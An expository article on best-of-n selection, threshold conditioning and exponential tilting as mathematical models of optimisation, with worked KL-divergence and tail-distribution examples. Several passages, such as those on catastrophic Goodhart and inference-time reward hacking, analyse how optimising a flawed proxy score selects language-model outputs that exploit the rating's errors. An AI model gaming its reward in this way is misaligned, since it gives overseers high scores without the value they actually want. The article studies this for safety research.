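# Best-of-n selection, conditioning and exponential tilting as models of optimisation

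## Options, proxy scores and the tails of a distribution

Best-of-n selection, conditioning and exponential tilting are three models of optimisation. Each starts with a probability distribution over options and a numerical score for each one, and produces a new distribution in which high-scoring options are more likely. Researchers in AI safety use these models to study what happens when a strong search process optimises a score that only roughly matches what people want. The same mathematics applies to a committee that ranks grant proposals.

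### The set-up

Suppose an organisation needs a plan. Some process generates candidates, a reviewer rates each one, and the organisation chooses by rating. The base distribution is the distribution over plans before any selection. When a language model writes the plans, this is the model's own output distribution, known as the reference policy in papers on language models. The rating is the proxy score, U. The organisation cares about the true value, V, which is how well the plan would turn out. The error is the difference, X = U − V, so a plan with a rating of 7 and a true value of 4 has an error of 3. F(u) is the probability that a plan drawn from the base distribution has a proxy score of u or less.

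*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on flawed measurements, contains a version of this example in which one draws a random 10,000-bit document and keeps it only if human readers rate it highly as a research proposal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work with a general set of "proposals", which may be research papers, strategic plans or the weights of a neural network. They write M for the measure, G for the goal and ξ for the discrepancy, which are U, V and X here.

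The use of a base distribution needs some justification, since a set of plans has no probabilities of its own. El-Mhamdi and Hoang introduce one because the correlation between a measure and a goal is defined only once each proposal has a probability. They add that the distribution may already reflect a great deal of optimisation. It could, for example, be the distribution of neural networks that 100,000 training steps produce from random starting points. A reviewer commenting beneath *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the essay never discusses what its distribution means, and guesses that it represents something like a preference for simple solutions. The objection is reasonable, because a plan is rare only relative to some way of generating plans, and the same rating can have extreme values under one generator and none under another. With a language model, the generator is at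 least a definite object that one can sample from.

### Why theorists replace the optimiser with a rule

Real optimisers differ in ways that are hard to analyse. Gradient descent adjusts millions of parameters in small steps, in evolution each generation descends from the survivors of the last, and a hiring manager reads a pile of applications. A theorist who wants a general result can ignore the mechanism and model only how the probability of each option changes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, do this by conditioning on ever higher values of the measure, and call the approach "mechanism agnostic". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, also let their decision-maker set a threshold on the measure. They say they do this for simplicity and that other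 kinds of selection pressure exist.

All three rules depend only on an option's score, so two plans with the same score keep the relative odds they had under the base distribution. A real optimiser may not preserve those odds. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that gradient descent has many biases towards some solutions over others, and that conditioning leaves them out.

Under best-of-n selection, one draws n plans independently from the base distribution and keeps the plan with the highest rating. Threshold conditioning restricts the base distribution to plans with a rating of at least t, which leaves some top fraction α of them; MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a decision procedure of this type, Taylor's "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the top 10% of actions. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each plan by exp(βU) and rescales the results to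 sum to 1, where the inverse temperature β sets the strength of the tilt. (In some papers β stands for the reciprocal of this quantity.)

### Density ratio and KL divergence

Every rule of this kind multiplies an option's base probability by a density ratio, w, which is the option's new probability divided by its base probability.

For example, a base distribution might contain only two plans, a routine one with probability 0.9 and an ambitious one with probability 0.1 and a higher rating. Suppose selection changes both probabilities to 0.5. The density ratio w is then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for the routine plan and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the ambitious plan. The average of w under the base distribution is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) + 0.1 × 5 = 1, because the new probabilities sum to 1.

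The density ratio turns any question about the new distribution into one about the old. For any quantity c that depends on the option,

expected c after selection = expected value of w × c under the base distribution.

If w never exceeds 5, the expected value of any nonnegative measure of harm can grow at most fivefold. An option with base probability zero stays at zero, whatever its score.

One often wants a single number for how far selection has moved the distribution as a whole. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the standard formula, in which P is the new distribution and Q the base:

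KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) ).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio w, so the KL divergence is the expected value of log w under the new distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the two-plan example the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.56) + 0.5 × ln(5), or about 0.51 nats. If selection had made the ambitious plan certain, its density ratio would have been 10 and the divergence ln(10), or about 2.30 nats.

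The KL divergence averages the log density ratio over the new distribution, so a huge ratio adds little if the option stays rare. For example, suppose a plan's probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, while all the others shrink in proportion. The plan's density ratio is 100,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats. If the plan has an ordinary rating, the average rating barely changes, but if its rating is in the millions, the average rises by hundreds. The effect therefore depends heavily on whether ratings that large exist and how rare they are.

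### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a score distribution is the function 1 − F(u), the probability that a draw from the base distribution scores above u. All the tails below eventually fall to zero, but at very different speeds, and the natural yardstick for speed is an exponential. The moment generating function makes the comparison exact:

M(β) = expected value of exp(βU) under the base distribution.

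For a given β above 0, the factor exp(βu) grows with the score u, while the probability of high scores shrinks. M(β) is finite if that probability shrinks fast enough and infinite otherwise. Exponential tilting divides by M(β) to make its probabilities sum to 1, so the tilt exists only where M(β) is finite.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if M(β) is infinite for every β above 0, and light-tailed otherwise. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) uses this definition, and *The principle of a single big jump*, a paper on random walks, describes the same property as having no exponential moments. Kwa and colleagues instead require that exp(βu) × (1 − F(u)) grow without limit for every positive β. The two definitions agree for all the distributions in the table below.

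A Pareto distribution shows how the condition works. Let the probability of exceeding u be 1/u² for u above 1, and choose a weak tilt, β = 0.1. The product of exp(0.1u) and this tail probability falls to about 0.02 at u = 20, then rises to 2.2 at u = 100 and over 12,000 at u = 200. With a smaller positive β, the product would still grow without bound, but the growth would start at a larger u.

Some light-tailed distributions can be tilted by any β, and others only by β below some limit. For a normal distribution, or for any score with an upper limit, M(β) is finite at every β. For an exponential distribution with rate λ, which is also light-tailed, the tail is exp(−λu) and M(β) equals λ/(λ − β) when β < λ but is infinite when β ≥ λ, so tilting is possible only for β below λ.

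The table compares a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential with rate 1, a lognormal (the exponential of that normal variable) and the Pareto distribution just described.

| Distribution | Above 5 | Above 10 | Above 20 | M(β) is finite for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | every β |
| Exponential | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | β below 1 |
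| Lognormal | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.0014 | no β above 0 |
| Pareto | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | no β above 0 |

The normal probabilities come from *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008), converted from percentages, and the rest are calculated from the formulas. Going from 10 units to 20 divides the Pareto probability by 4, the exponential by about 22,000 and the normal by a number with 66 digits. The lognormal probability starts above the Pareto but is below it by 20 units. This can happen because these classes describe the far end of a distribution and give little information about its middle. The units are also not perfectly comparable, since this Pareto distribution has no finite standard deviation to use as a unit.

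Tails also differ in the chance that a score already above a given height is at least one unit higher. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that a normal score at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has a less than 1% chance of reaching 5, and the chance of each further step is smaller still. For the exponential, the chance of another unit is 37% at every height. For the Pareto, it is 64% at a score of 4 and 98% at a score of 100. A distribution is long-tailed when this chance approaches 1 as the height increases.

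Some theorems need a slightly stronger property. A distribution is subexponential if the probability that the sum of two independent scores exceeds u, divided by the probability that a single score does, tends to 2 as u grows. The limit is 2 because either score could exceed u by itself, and other routes to a large sum, such as two fairly large scores together, contribute almost nothing. Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. By contrast, a very large sum of two normal scores is most likely split evenly between them. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) explains that every subexponential distribution is long-tailed and every long-tailed one is heavy-tailed, but neither statement holds in reverse. The exceptions are somewhat contrived, and the lognormal and the Pareto belong to all three classes. Another branch of statistics uses "subexponential" for tails that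 fall at least as fast as an exponential, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

The choice of class matters because a normal curve can look adequate on ordinary data and be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude in the region where strong selection operates. Two examples come from finance, though they are not evidence about the ratings of plans or the outputs of language models. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs described market moves in August 2007 as 25-standard-deviation events, several days in a row. Dowd and colleagues calculate that, under a normal distribution, one such day should come about once in 10¹³⁵ years. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats a similar claim by partners of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, who explained its collapse in 1998 as a "10 sigma" loss. Under a power-law alternative of the same scale, an event of that size has a probability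 of 1 in 203. Even someone who had given the power law a prior chance of one in ten billion should drop the normal distribution after one such loss.

A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so their scores have a maximum and M(β) is always finite. Strictly speaking, the scores therefore cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues accept this, but treat a score as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers.

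### Existence, true value and Goodhart's law

Whether a selection rule yields a well-defined distribution with a finite expected score is a separate question from whether true value rises with the score. If the rating is perfect, so that U = V, and has the Pareto distribution above, exponential tilting has no solution at any strength, even though there is no error to exploit. Conversely, true value can fall even when every distribution exists and every expectation is finite. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with a handful of outputs, in which one of two proxies gives high scores to outputs that are poor and initially rare. As an entropy-regularised optimiser, a relative of exponential tilting, optimises that proxy, true reward climbs to about 0.67 and then falls to about 0.40.

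This second kind of problem is called Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it. The regressional form is the simplest, and in their view nobody can avoid it, because selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise. If true value and error are independent normal variables with mean 0 and equal variance, a plan with a rating of 4 has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2.

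In that model the organisation should still prefer the plan with the higher rating, because each extra point of rating adds half a point of true value on average, however high the rating goes. This need not hold if the distributions are not normal. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, a very high rating is almost always due to one large error, and expected true value can fall back to its level under the base distribution while the score grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

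## Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection needs only a source of candidates and a way to score them. With n = 1 it is a draw from the base distribution, and increasing n strengthens the selection.

### The distribution of the winner

Suppose that scores are continuous, so that two draws never tie. For a plan with score u to win, one of the n draws has to produce that plan and the other n − 1 all have to score below u. Each of the others does so with probability F(u), and because the draws are independent, all of them do with probability F(u)^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the one that produces the plan, so selection multiplies its base probability by the density ratio

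w = n × F(U)^(n−1).

The winning score, the highest of the n scores, is at most u with probability F(u)^n, since all n scores have to be at most u (Boucheron and Thomas, 2012, *Concentration inequalities for order statistics*).

The density ratio is easier to read in terms of the quantile q = F(U), the fraction of the base distribution that scores no higher than the plan in question. Under the base distribution, q is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile has density n·q^(n−1) and an average of n/(n + 1). With n = 64, a plan at the median has a density ratio of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ and practically never wins. The ratio reaches 1 at q = 0.936 and 64 at the very top, so selection makes about 94% of plans less likely and the rest more likely. (Since q^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) log q), best-of-n is also an exponential tilt in which the log-quantile takes the place of the score.)

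### The cap on the density ratio, and the role of ranks

F(U) is never more than 1, so the density ratio never exceeds n. The bound holds because the winner is one of n ordinary draws, and n draws are at most n times as likely as one draw to include any given outcome. If one plan in a million has a hidden, disastrous flaw, best-of-64 picks such a plan with probability at most 64 in a million, even when those plans have the highest ratings.

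The formula also depends on the score only through F(U), which reflects rank, so any strictly increasing transformation of the ratings leaves the winner unchanged. For example, exponentiating a normal score gives a lognormal one, which turns a light tail into a heavy one. The tail affects how large the winning score is, but best-of-n picks the same plan from every batch. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this invariance with an argument that uses only the order of the scores. The invariance also justifies a common simplification. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1, which loses little generality because a continuous score can be replaced with its quantile.

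As n grows, the winner tends to come from a smaller top fraction of the base distribution. The probability that it comes from the top 1/n is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63% for large n, and for the top 3/n it is about 95%. At n = 64, 47% of winners lie above the 99th percentile, which only 1% of ordinary draws exceed. Gui and colleagues point out that the usual tests of a reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings, average over the whole distribution, so a defect confined to that region barely changes their results. A defect in the top 1/10,000 of scores affects at most 0.64% of runs of best-of-64, but up to 63% of runs of best-of-10,000. Someone who tests selection only at the smaller n would probably miss it, and true value can start to fall at an n that nobody has tried.

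### The KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average of log w over winners, and log w = log n + (n − 1) log q. That leaves only the average of log q to find. The winner's quantile is below exp(−s) with probability exp(−ns), so −log q has an exponential distribution with rate n, and its mean is 1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.40 nats at n = 10, 3.17 at n = 64, 3.62 at n = 100 and 8.21 at n = 10,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* mentions log n as the naive guess, since best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. The exact value is nearly one nat lower because best-of-n spreads its choices more widely than the top 1/n.

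For large n, doubling the number of draws adds only about 0.7 nats, and each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many draws. OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically covered a distance of 10 nats in tasks such as summarisation. OpenAI calculates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per answer to go that far, and concludes that the method suits only small amounts of optimisation.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same formula in a way that shows why it does not depend on the shape of the score distribution. One can write any score as an increasing function of an exponential variable, and the highest of n scores is then the same function of the highest of n exponentials. Applying a one-to-one function to both distributions does not change the KL divergence between them, so one calculation for exponentials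 covers every continuous score. If the function is not one-to-one, the divergence cannot increase, but it may decrease.

Mroueh also bounds other measures of distance. Total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, is at most 0.92 at n = 64. Rényi divergences give large density ratios more weight as their order parameter increases. As the order grows, their bound tends to log n, the logarithm of the cap on w.

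### Discrete options and ties

OpenAI states the KL formula for distributions without point masses, meaning that no single option has positive probability. A language model's outputs are all point masses. Researchers still used the formula as an equality for years, until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2025) showed that it is only an upper bound for discrete outputs.

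The derivation starts from the exact probability that an option wins. If every option has a different score, option y wins when at least one of the n draws is y and none scores higher. The probability of this is F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n, where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower.

Their simplest example is a model with two outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2, where the score equals the output. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2^n. The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the model is log 2 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2^n, so it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats.

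| n | True KL (nats) | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 1.403 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 3.615 |
| 10,000 | 0.693 | 8.210 |

The gap between the last two columns grows without limit. Output 1 has base probability 1/2, so its density ratio cannot exceed 2, even when the cap of n is larger. In general, an output with base probability p cannot have a density ratio above 1/p.

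Ties have the same effect. Suppose a grader marks millions of different essays as pass or fail, half of them pass, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. It then at most doubles the probability of each passing essay, and the middle column of the table gives the KL divergence, however many essays there are.

When the scores are all different, the error depends on how often the same output comes up twice in n draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For best-of-100, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats when no output is more likely than about one in two million. A long essay should meet this condition easily, but a one-word answer will not. In tests with Gemma 9B, a Google language model, the formula was already noticeably too high at n of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?".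 Beirami and colleagues chose these prompts by hand, so the tests show that the error occurs in practice but not how common it is.

The true KL divergence can also rise in steps. Another of their examples has five outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off near log 4 (1.4 nats) once best-of-n reliably finds the second-best output. It stays there until n approaches 10,000 and the best output begins to appear, then climbs towards log 10,000 (9.2 nats).

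Published curves that plot reward against the formula overstate how far best-of-n moved from the reference policy, so its real trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as those curves suggest. Beirami and colleagues propose a replacement estimate that uses the selected response's probability under the reference policy, and it was close to the true divergence in their examples. They conjecture, without proof, that the estimate is never below the true value on average, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials support this.

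### How high the top score goes

The shape of the tail largely determines the winning score, though it does not affect which plan wins. The winning score is roughly the value u that one draw in n exceeds, which solves 1 − F(u) = 1/n. For an exponential distribution with rate 1, the solution is log n. For a Pareto distribution with index a, where the probability of exceeding u is 1/u^a for u above 1, it is n^(1/a). For a standard normal, whose tail falls roughly like exp(−u²/2), it is about √(2 log n).

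The expected maximum is known exactly for two of these. For the exponential, Boucheron and Thomas use a representation due to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. It can be pictured with n light bulbs, switched on together, whose lifetimes are independent exponentials with mean 1. The first failure comes after 1/n on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which burns alone for an average of 1. The expected longest lifetime is therefore the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which exceeds log n by about 0.58 when n is large. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives an exact formula for the Pareto in terms of the beta function. For the Pareto distribution of the previous section, which has a = 2, the expected maximum is approximately √(πn).

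The table shows the expected top score, with the expected gain from one more draw in brackets. The normal values come from numerical calculation. The formula √(2 log n) overstates them, giving 4.29 at n = 10,000, where the true value is 3.85.

| n | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 (+0.048) | 2.93 (+0.091) | 5.68 (+0.27) |
| 100 | 2.51 (+0.0036) | 5.19 (+0.0099) | 17.7 (+0.088) |
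| 10,000 | 3.85 (+0.000025) | 9.79 (+0.0001) | 177 (+0.0089) |

Going from 10 draws to 10,000 multiplies the expected top score by 2.5 for the normal, 3.3 for the exponential and 31 for the Pareto.

One more draw changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner, as Gui and colleagues explain. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest, so this happens with probability 1/(n + 1) in all three columns. The columns differ because the average winning margin differs. A new draw that wins beats a normal record by an average of 0.52 at n = 10, 0.36 at n = 100 and 0.25 at n = 10,000. It beats an exponential record by an average of exactly 1 at every n, because an exponential variable that has passed some level exceeds it by 1 on average, however high the level is. For the Pareto, the average margin grows from 3.0 to 8.9 to 89 over the same values of n. As n grows, one more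 draw adds less to the expected score in every case, but with a Pareto score the larger margins make up for much of the falling chance of winning.

The tail also affects how much the top score varies from one run to the next. For the normal, Boucheron and Thomas give a variance of order 1/log n, so the top score becomes more predictable as n increases. For the exponential, the variance approaches 1.64. For the Pareto with index 2, it is infinite at every n. With 10,000 draws from this Pareto, half of all runs have a top score below 120, and one in twenty has a top score above 440.

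### When the expected score is infinite

If the Pareto index is 1 or less, the base distribution and the best-of-n score both have infinite means. With an index of 1, a single draw exceeds a large u with probability 1/u, and the best of n draws exceeds it with probability about n/u. Both probabilities fall too slowly as u grows for the means to be finite.

Only the expected score is infinite. The winner's score is still at most u with probability (1 − 1/u)^n, which gives a median of about 145 at n = 100. The density ratio is still at most 100 and the KL divergence is 3.62 nats. If an organisation ran best-of-100 many times, its average score would be finite after any number of runs, but occasional enormous scores would keep pulling the average up, and it would never settle. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* makes this point about averages in general. The paper also says that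 the expected maximum grows like n^(1/a) for every positive index a. That cannot be right when a is 1 or less, because the expectation is then infinite, although the median still grows at that rate.

The mean is already infinite at n = 1, so selection does not cause it. If scores are nonnegative and have a finite mean under the base distribution, the expected top score is at most n times that mean, because selection multiplies the density at any score by at most n.

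### Where the model fits

Best-of-n describes some procedures exactly. OpenAI used it with WebGPT, a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, and found that choosing the best of 64 answers outperformed training the model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests that this was partly because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites. Best-of-n also describes a random search that tries a fixed number of settings and keeps the best, and a funder who backs the top proposal out of 100 unrelated applications. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

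These procedures also take little compute to study. From a stored pool of scored draws, one can work out the average result of best-of-n for every n up to the size of the pool, by calculating how often each draw would be the best in a random subset of size n. With four draws and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top draw is the best in three of them, the second in two and the third in one. A pool of 256 draws gives no direct evidence about best-of-10,000.

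The model's main omission is adaptive search, in which earlier scores influence what the searcher tries next. Suppose the options are random strings of 100 bits and the score is the number of ones. A searcher who starts with a random string, flips each bit in turn and keeps the flips that raise the score will reach 100 ones after scoring 101 strings. That string has a base probability of 1/2^100, so its density ratio is about 10³⁰ and the KL divergence is 69 nats. Best-of-101 scores the same number of strings but cannot raise any string's probability by more than a factor of 101, and it typically ends with 62 or 63 ones. The number of options an adaptive searcher examines therefore puts no comparable limit on how far it can move from the base distribution.

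Repeated rounds of selection and retraining are an intermediate case. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers trained the language model further on best-of-n winners. If such training reproduced the winners' distribution exactly, a second round of best-of-100 would raise F^100 to the 100th power, giving F^10,000, the same distribution as a single round of best-of-10,000. The density ratio relative to the original model could then reach 10,000, even though each round chose among only 100 candidates.

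## Conditioning on a score threshold

Threshold conditioning discards every option that scores below a fixed threshold t and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. For example, a funder might reject every proposal rated below 8 and then draw the winner by lot from the rest. The strength of selection depends on how high the threshold is, and the definition does not involve the number of options examined.

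### The density ratio and "bits of optimisation"

Let α be the probability that a draw from the base distribution scores at least t. Rescaling divides the probability of every surviving option by α, so the density ratio is

w = 1/α if U ≥ t, and w = 0 if U < t.

With α = 0.01, every survivor becomes 100 times as likely, whether it barely passes or has the highest rating of all. All survivors have the same log w, so the KL divergence is simply that value:

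KL = log(1/α),

which is 4.61 nats for the top 1%. Every Rényi divergence has this value too, because no survivor has a larger density ratio than any other.

One can specify either t or α. If α is fixed, only ranks matter, as in best-of-n. Ties complicate this because if a grader passes half of all essays and makes no finer distinctions, no threshold isolates the top 10%. The usual remedy is to divide the 10% among the tied essays in proportion to their base probabilities. Each passing essay then has a density ratio of 2, and the KL divergence is log 2 instead of the log 10 it would be without ties.

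With base-2 logarithms, log(1/α) is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the surviving fraction. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring the power of any optimisation process in this way, with α as the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes, which is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. It also replaces the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution, which corresponds to the base distribution here.

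By this measure, a plan exactly at the threshold for the top millionth has about 20 bits, which equals the KL divergence in bits, and survivors above the threshold have more. With continuous scores, the share of the base distribution that does at least as well as a random survivor is uniform between 0 and α, and its negative logarithm averages log(1/α) + 1 nats. A survivor therefore averages 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, more than the KL divergence. Even an unselected draw averages 1.44 bits, although its KL divergence from the base distribution is zero.

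### The nearest distribution that always passes

The conditioned distribution P_t is the closest distribution to the base distribution P, in KL divergence, among those in which every option passes the threshold.

To prove this, split the density ratio of Q into two factors, Q/P = (Q/P_t) × (P_t/P). The second factor equals 1/α for every option that passes, and Q produces no others. Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives

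KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_t) + log(1/α).

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when Q = P_t. Any other distribution whose samples always pass the threshold is therefore further from the base, by exactly its divergence from P_t.

In *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling*, Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues (2025) use this result for generative models of physical systems, whose outputs should obey laws such as conservation of energy. They note that it is a special case of the "I-projection" that Csiszár studied in 1975, and prove that penalising violations at any finite strength cannot achieve the same thing. For example, if options score 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and 1% pass under the base distribution, then after exponential tilting failures still make up 40% of the result at β = 5 and 0.4% at β = 10, and disappear only as β tends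 to infinity.

Probability theorists also use the identity KL(P_t‖P) = log(1/α) to calculate the probability α of a rare event from the KL divergence. *Information projection and Large deviation*, a chapter of Polyanskiy and Wu's lecture notes (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2015), uses the identity in proving how fast the probability of an unusually high average falls as the number of draws increases.

Conditioning can be combined with a preference for higher scores. *The concentration game* (Balsubramani, 2026) considers distributions confined to an allowed set and maximises expected score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base distribution. The optimum is the base distribution conditioned on the set and then exponentially tilted towards higher scores. With zero tilt, this is plain conditioning, and outcomes in the set keep their relative base probabilities.

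### The highest expected score under a cap

The conditioned distribution also has the highest expected score among all distributions whose density ratio never exceeds 1/α, provided that this expectation is finite.

The intuition is that one has a fixed amount of probability to hand out and a limit on how much each option can take, so the best policy is to fill the highest-scoring options to the limit. For the proof, let w be the density ratio of the conditioned distribution and v any other density ratio that respects the cap. Both average 1 under the base distribution, so subtracting t from the score does not affect the comparison:

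expected score under w − expected score under v = base average of (w − v)(U − t).

Above the threshold, w is at the cap, so neither w − v nor U − t is negative. Below it, w is 0, so w − v is zero or negative, and U − t is negative. The product of the two factors is therefore never negative, so the conditioned distribution does at least as well as its rival.

Best-of-64, for example, has a density ratio of at most 64, so its expected score cannot be higher than that of a draw from the top 1/64. For an exponential score with rate 1, the expected score is 4.74 for best-of-64 and 5.16 for a draw from the top 1/64. The result holds for every increasing function of the score, as long as the expectations are finite, because the top fraction is the same for all of them.

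Finance has an equivalent result. A bank's expected shortfall at the 1% level is its average loss in the worst 1% of cases. If we treat the loss as the score, this is the expected score after conditioning on the top 1%. By the argument above, it is also the largest expected loss under any distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the bank's model does. This is called the dual form of expected shortfall. A bank that thinks its model may understate probabilities by up to a factor of 100 can therefore use expected shortfall as its worst-case expected loss.

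### How far above the threshold the survivors lie

A hard threshold might suggest that the selected option will usually be close to it. Whether it is depends on the tail. The mean excess is the average amount by which a survivor beats the threshold:

e(t) = expected value of U − t, given that U ≥ t.

The mean excess over a threshold t is the average amount by which scores above t exceed it. It equals the area under the tail 1 − F(u) beyond t, divided by the height of the tail at t. For an exponential with rate λ, the tail beyond any point is a scaled copy of the whole tail, so the mean excess is 1/λ at every threshold. For a Pareto distribution with index a above 1, it is t/(a − 1), which grows in proportion to the threshold. For a standard normal, it shrinks as t increases and is roughly 1/t when t is large.

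The table gives the threshold for each top fraction, with the mean excess in brackets. The distributions are the four introduced earlier.

| Top fraction α | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 (0.47) | 2.30 (1) | 3.60 (2.81) | 3.16 (3.16) |
| 0.01 | 2.33 (0.34) | 4.61 (1) | 10.2 (4.99) | 10 (10) |
| 0.0001 | 3.72 (0.24) | 9.21 (1) | 41.2 (12.8) | 100 (100) |

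In the bottom row, the average score above the threshold exceeds it by 6% for the normal, 11% for the exponential, 31% for the lognormal and 100% for the Pareto. The KL divergence is 9.21 nats in all four cases. The mean excess of a heavy-tailed score can grow more slowly than the threshold, as it does for the lognormal.

The mean somewhat overstates how far a typical Pareto survivor beats the threshold, because a few very large scores pull it up. With a threshold of 100, the median survivor scores 141, and one in ten scores above 316. The median excess is still 41% of the threshold, whereas the median normal survivor in the same row beats its threshold by less than 0.18. If the Pareto index is 1 or less, the mean excess is infinite, but the conditioned distribution still exists and its KL divergence is still log(1/α).

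Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 takes 6.8 more bits for the normal, 1.44 for the exponential and 0.64 for the Pareto, because the tails differ, as described earlier, in how likely a score above 4 is to also exceed 5.

### What the rule models

Kwa and colleagues suggest that conditioning could represent a satisficing agent, one that takes a random acceptable action instead of looking for the best. This holds only if the agent chooses among acceptable options in proportion to their base probabilities. An agent does so if it draws options independently from the base distribution and takes the first acceptable one, but not if it looks for the cheapest or easiest acceptable option.

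Taking the first acceptable draw is also a standard algorithm called rejection sampling. It draws from the base distribution until a score reaches t, which takes 1/α draws on average. A selection of 10 bits therefore needs about a thousand draws, and one of 20 bits needs about a million. The number of draws varies from run to run, and the procedure never ends if no option can reach the threshold. Best-of-n always returns a candidate after n draws, even if every candidate is poor.

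A generative model may be able to produce conditioned samples directly. Suppose a model has learned from documents labelled with their ratings, and a user asks for one with a rating of at least 9. If the model has learned the joint distribution of documents and ratings perfectly, its answer is a draw from the conditioned distribution. A real model has seen few or no documents with the highest ratings, so it has to extrapolate when asked for one, and its outputs might not earn the requested rating.

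Some optimisers apply the threshold rule repeatedly. The cross-entropy method draws a sample of solutions, keeps the top-scoring percentage, refits the distribution to them and repeats. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that with noisy evaluations this does not maximise the expected score of a solution. Suppose a safe plan always scores 5, while a risky plan scores 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. If the two are equally common at first, the top 10% of evaluations all belong to the risky plan. The next round contains only risky plans, and the average score falls from 3.5 to 2.

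Taylor's quantilizer adopts the threshold rule as a design. The abstract published by MIRI motivates it with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If people trust the base distribution, the cap on the density ratio limits how much more likely a quantilizer can make any harmful action. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues, however, that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying generative model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings.

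### Whether conditioning counts as optimisation

If conditioning is a kind of optimisation, arguments about the dangers of powerful optimisers may also apply to a generative model that is merely asked for an excellent plan. Researchers disagree about this, though they agree on the mathematics.

Those who see conditioning and optimisation as nearly equivalent can cite the variational results, which show that the conditioned distribution exactly solves one problem that minimises KL divergence and another that maximises expected score. Yudkowsky's measure also depends only on the result, so an outcome in the top billionth represents at least 30 bits however it was produced. A plan that good may be very unlike ordinary plans, and a flawed rating of it can be just as misleading whether the plan came from a search or a conditional sampler.

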